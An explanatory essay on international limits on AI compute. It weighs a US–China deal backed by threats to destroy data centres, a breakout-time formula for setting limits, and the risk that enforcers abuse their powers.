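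Forethought is most worried that the other country would decide against carrying out its threat to destroy a cheater's data centres. By 2040, the plan gives the United States 35% of the world's compute and China 20%, but the United States would hold 80% of the protected reserves and China 8%. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the new data centres and end up with a tenth of America's compute, or leave them standing and keep more than half as much as America. China would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, which in practice means wrecking most of both economies. The threat may not deter anyone, because carrying it out would do so much damage to the country that made it.

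A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, adds that a government might trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China, for example, could gain by destroying both countries' data centres if its economy came to depend less on chips than America's. The evidence of a dangerous AI project might also be a disputed report by experts, which is less clear than radar evidence of a nuclear launch. The essay also objects that the plan has no procedure for settling ordinary disagreements. In one scene, the two presidents argue over a new training method, threaten each other and eventually agree to ban it. A co-author of the plan replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present situation, and invited better proposals.

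Getting both countries to sign may be harder still. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that the plan's writers put the chance of governments adopting it, or something like it, at 5% to 20%. In that interview, Kokotajlo favours starting with American regulation and then inviting China to match it.

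A simpler remedy is to avoid building the extra compute. Forethought leans towards banning new chip factories and data centres at first, and letting capabilities rise slowly through better methods. If that proves unsafe, governments can add chips later, whereas persuading owners to destroy existing chips would be very difficult. A contributor to Plan A prefers a similar version and thinks it could often gain 15 to 30 years. The drawback is that better methods leak to covert projects more easily than chips do, and may produce models whose reasoning people can't read. Forethought isn't sure which route is safer, but starting with fewer chips seems the better choice while nobody has shown that the threat of destruction would work.

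### Setting the limit by breakout time

Another proposal, published ahead of the September 2026 meeting between Trump and Xi, bases the limit on how long a cheater would need to develop dangerous capabilities. The Iran nuclear agreement aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from a bomb, a margin known as the breakout time. A limit on AI could similarly keep every developer a certain time away from dangerous capabilities, so that inspectors could catch a cheater before it developed them.

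Under the proposal, the estimated breakout time should be two to three years, in the hope that the true figure is at least one. The margin is this wide because AI speeds up AI research. A cheater that starts with a strong model will progress faster toward a dangerous one than a cheater that starts with a weak model, whereas having enriched uranium doesn't help anyone enrich more. A ceiling just below the dangerous level could therefore leave inspectors almost no time, even if every permitted model were harmless.

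A simplified formula shows how the overhang enters:

breakout time = log₁₀(D / F) / s

D is the training compute at which dangerous abilities appear, F is the largest run the cheater could do immediately, and s is how many factors of ten the cheater's methods improve by each year. The formula leaves out the time the run takes. If D is 1,000 times F and methods improve tenfold a year, the breakout time is three years. If research on methods stopped for everyone else but F kept growing fivefold a year, the breakout time would be 1.6 years at the end of the second year and would drop below one year before the end of the third.

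The ceiling on training runs doesn't appear in the formula. Lowering the ceiling helps indirectly, because the cheater has weaker models to assist its research, but it can't stop the breakout time from shrinking while chips accumulate. If F grew only 1.49-fold a year, as it would if a constant budget bought better chips each year, the breakout time two years later would still be about 2.7 years. A government that adopts this standard therefore has to limit how much compute anyone can gather as well as the size of a run.

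The proposal treats chips and models as partial substitutes, so a stronger permitted model requires a lower limit on chips. If someone publishes a more efficient method or the weights of a model above the limit, the authorities should tighten the limit on chips, the limit on models, or both. Because the proposal assumes that fully automated AI research is only one to two years away, it suggests destroying the weights of GPT-6 and of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1. This would set developers back only to the best downloadable models, which the proposal estimates are six to eight months behind.

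A breakout rule is in tension with Stein-Perlman's case for high ceilings. Fewer developers can break a high ceiling, but any that do may already be close to danger. A low ceiling gives inspectors more time but many more potential cheaters to watch, and the countries that obey it give up more. The rule also needs estimates of D and s, which nobody can measure well. Its main advantage is that it ties the limit to inspectors' reaction time, which governments can test with exercises.

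### Who controls the enforcers?

The harder a limit is to enforce, the more power its enforcers need, and Carlsmith worries that they could abuse it. He is less concerned about domestic regulation, because a regulator can approve a technology without controlling it. For example, the US aviation authority certifies aircraft, but several competing companies build them.

That separation is much harder between rival countries. To approve a new American model, an international body would need to see how its developer trained it. If Chinese staff took part in the review, the United States would expect its secrets to reach China, and perhaps a covert project there. To avoid this problem, the countries could share all their methods or merge their work into one project, or one of them could become strong enough to impose the rules on everyone else. A single project or a dominant country would concentrate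 control over the most powerful AI. If the countries shared everything, the leading one would lose its advantage, possibly to the benefit of an authoritarian state.

Policing algorithms would require even more intrusive powers than policing compute, because a few researchers with hidden chips are harder to detect than a large data centre. Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to rule out such projects much more frightening than controls on compute. He doesn't treat this danger as a decisive argument against limits, because unrestrained development could also put enormous power in the hands of a few companies or one government. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies, requiring transparency and giving the powers an expiry date.

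Plan A tries to spread power by letting many companies in several countries reach the frontier and by making their research public. But *Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments could read most of what people ask AI systems to do. At full scale, only 100,000 H100-equivalents would come with a guarantee that operators keep no records. Another 100 million would have a weaker guarantee, and the remaining 100 billion, about 99.9% of the compute, would have none. The author who replied said the plan would still work if a much larger share of the compute were private.

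Tracking chips is less intrusive than reading what runs on them. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* rejects the complaint that tracking would create a "global panopticon", since its purpose is to let the United States and China know where the chips are. A ceiling on run size requires little more than the chips' locations and a count of operations. An audit requires access to the model, and a ban on secret research may require watching the researchers.

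An expiry date, one of Carlsmith's safeguards against abuse, brings back the problem of a sudden ending. If the enforcers' powers lapse on a known day while developers can train models 25 times the permitted size, the expiry allows a sudden jump to that size. The law could let the most intrusive powers expire early and keep the size limit until the gap between what is permitted and what developers can train has closed, with an independent body or a court reviewing the limit in the meantime.
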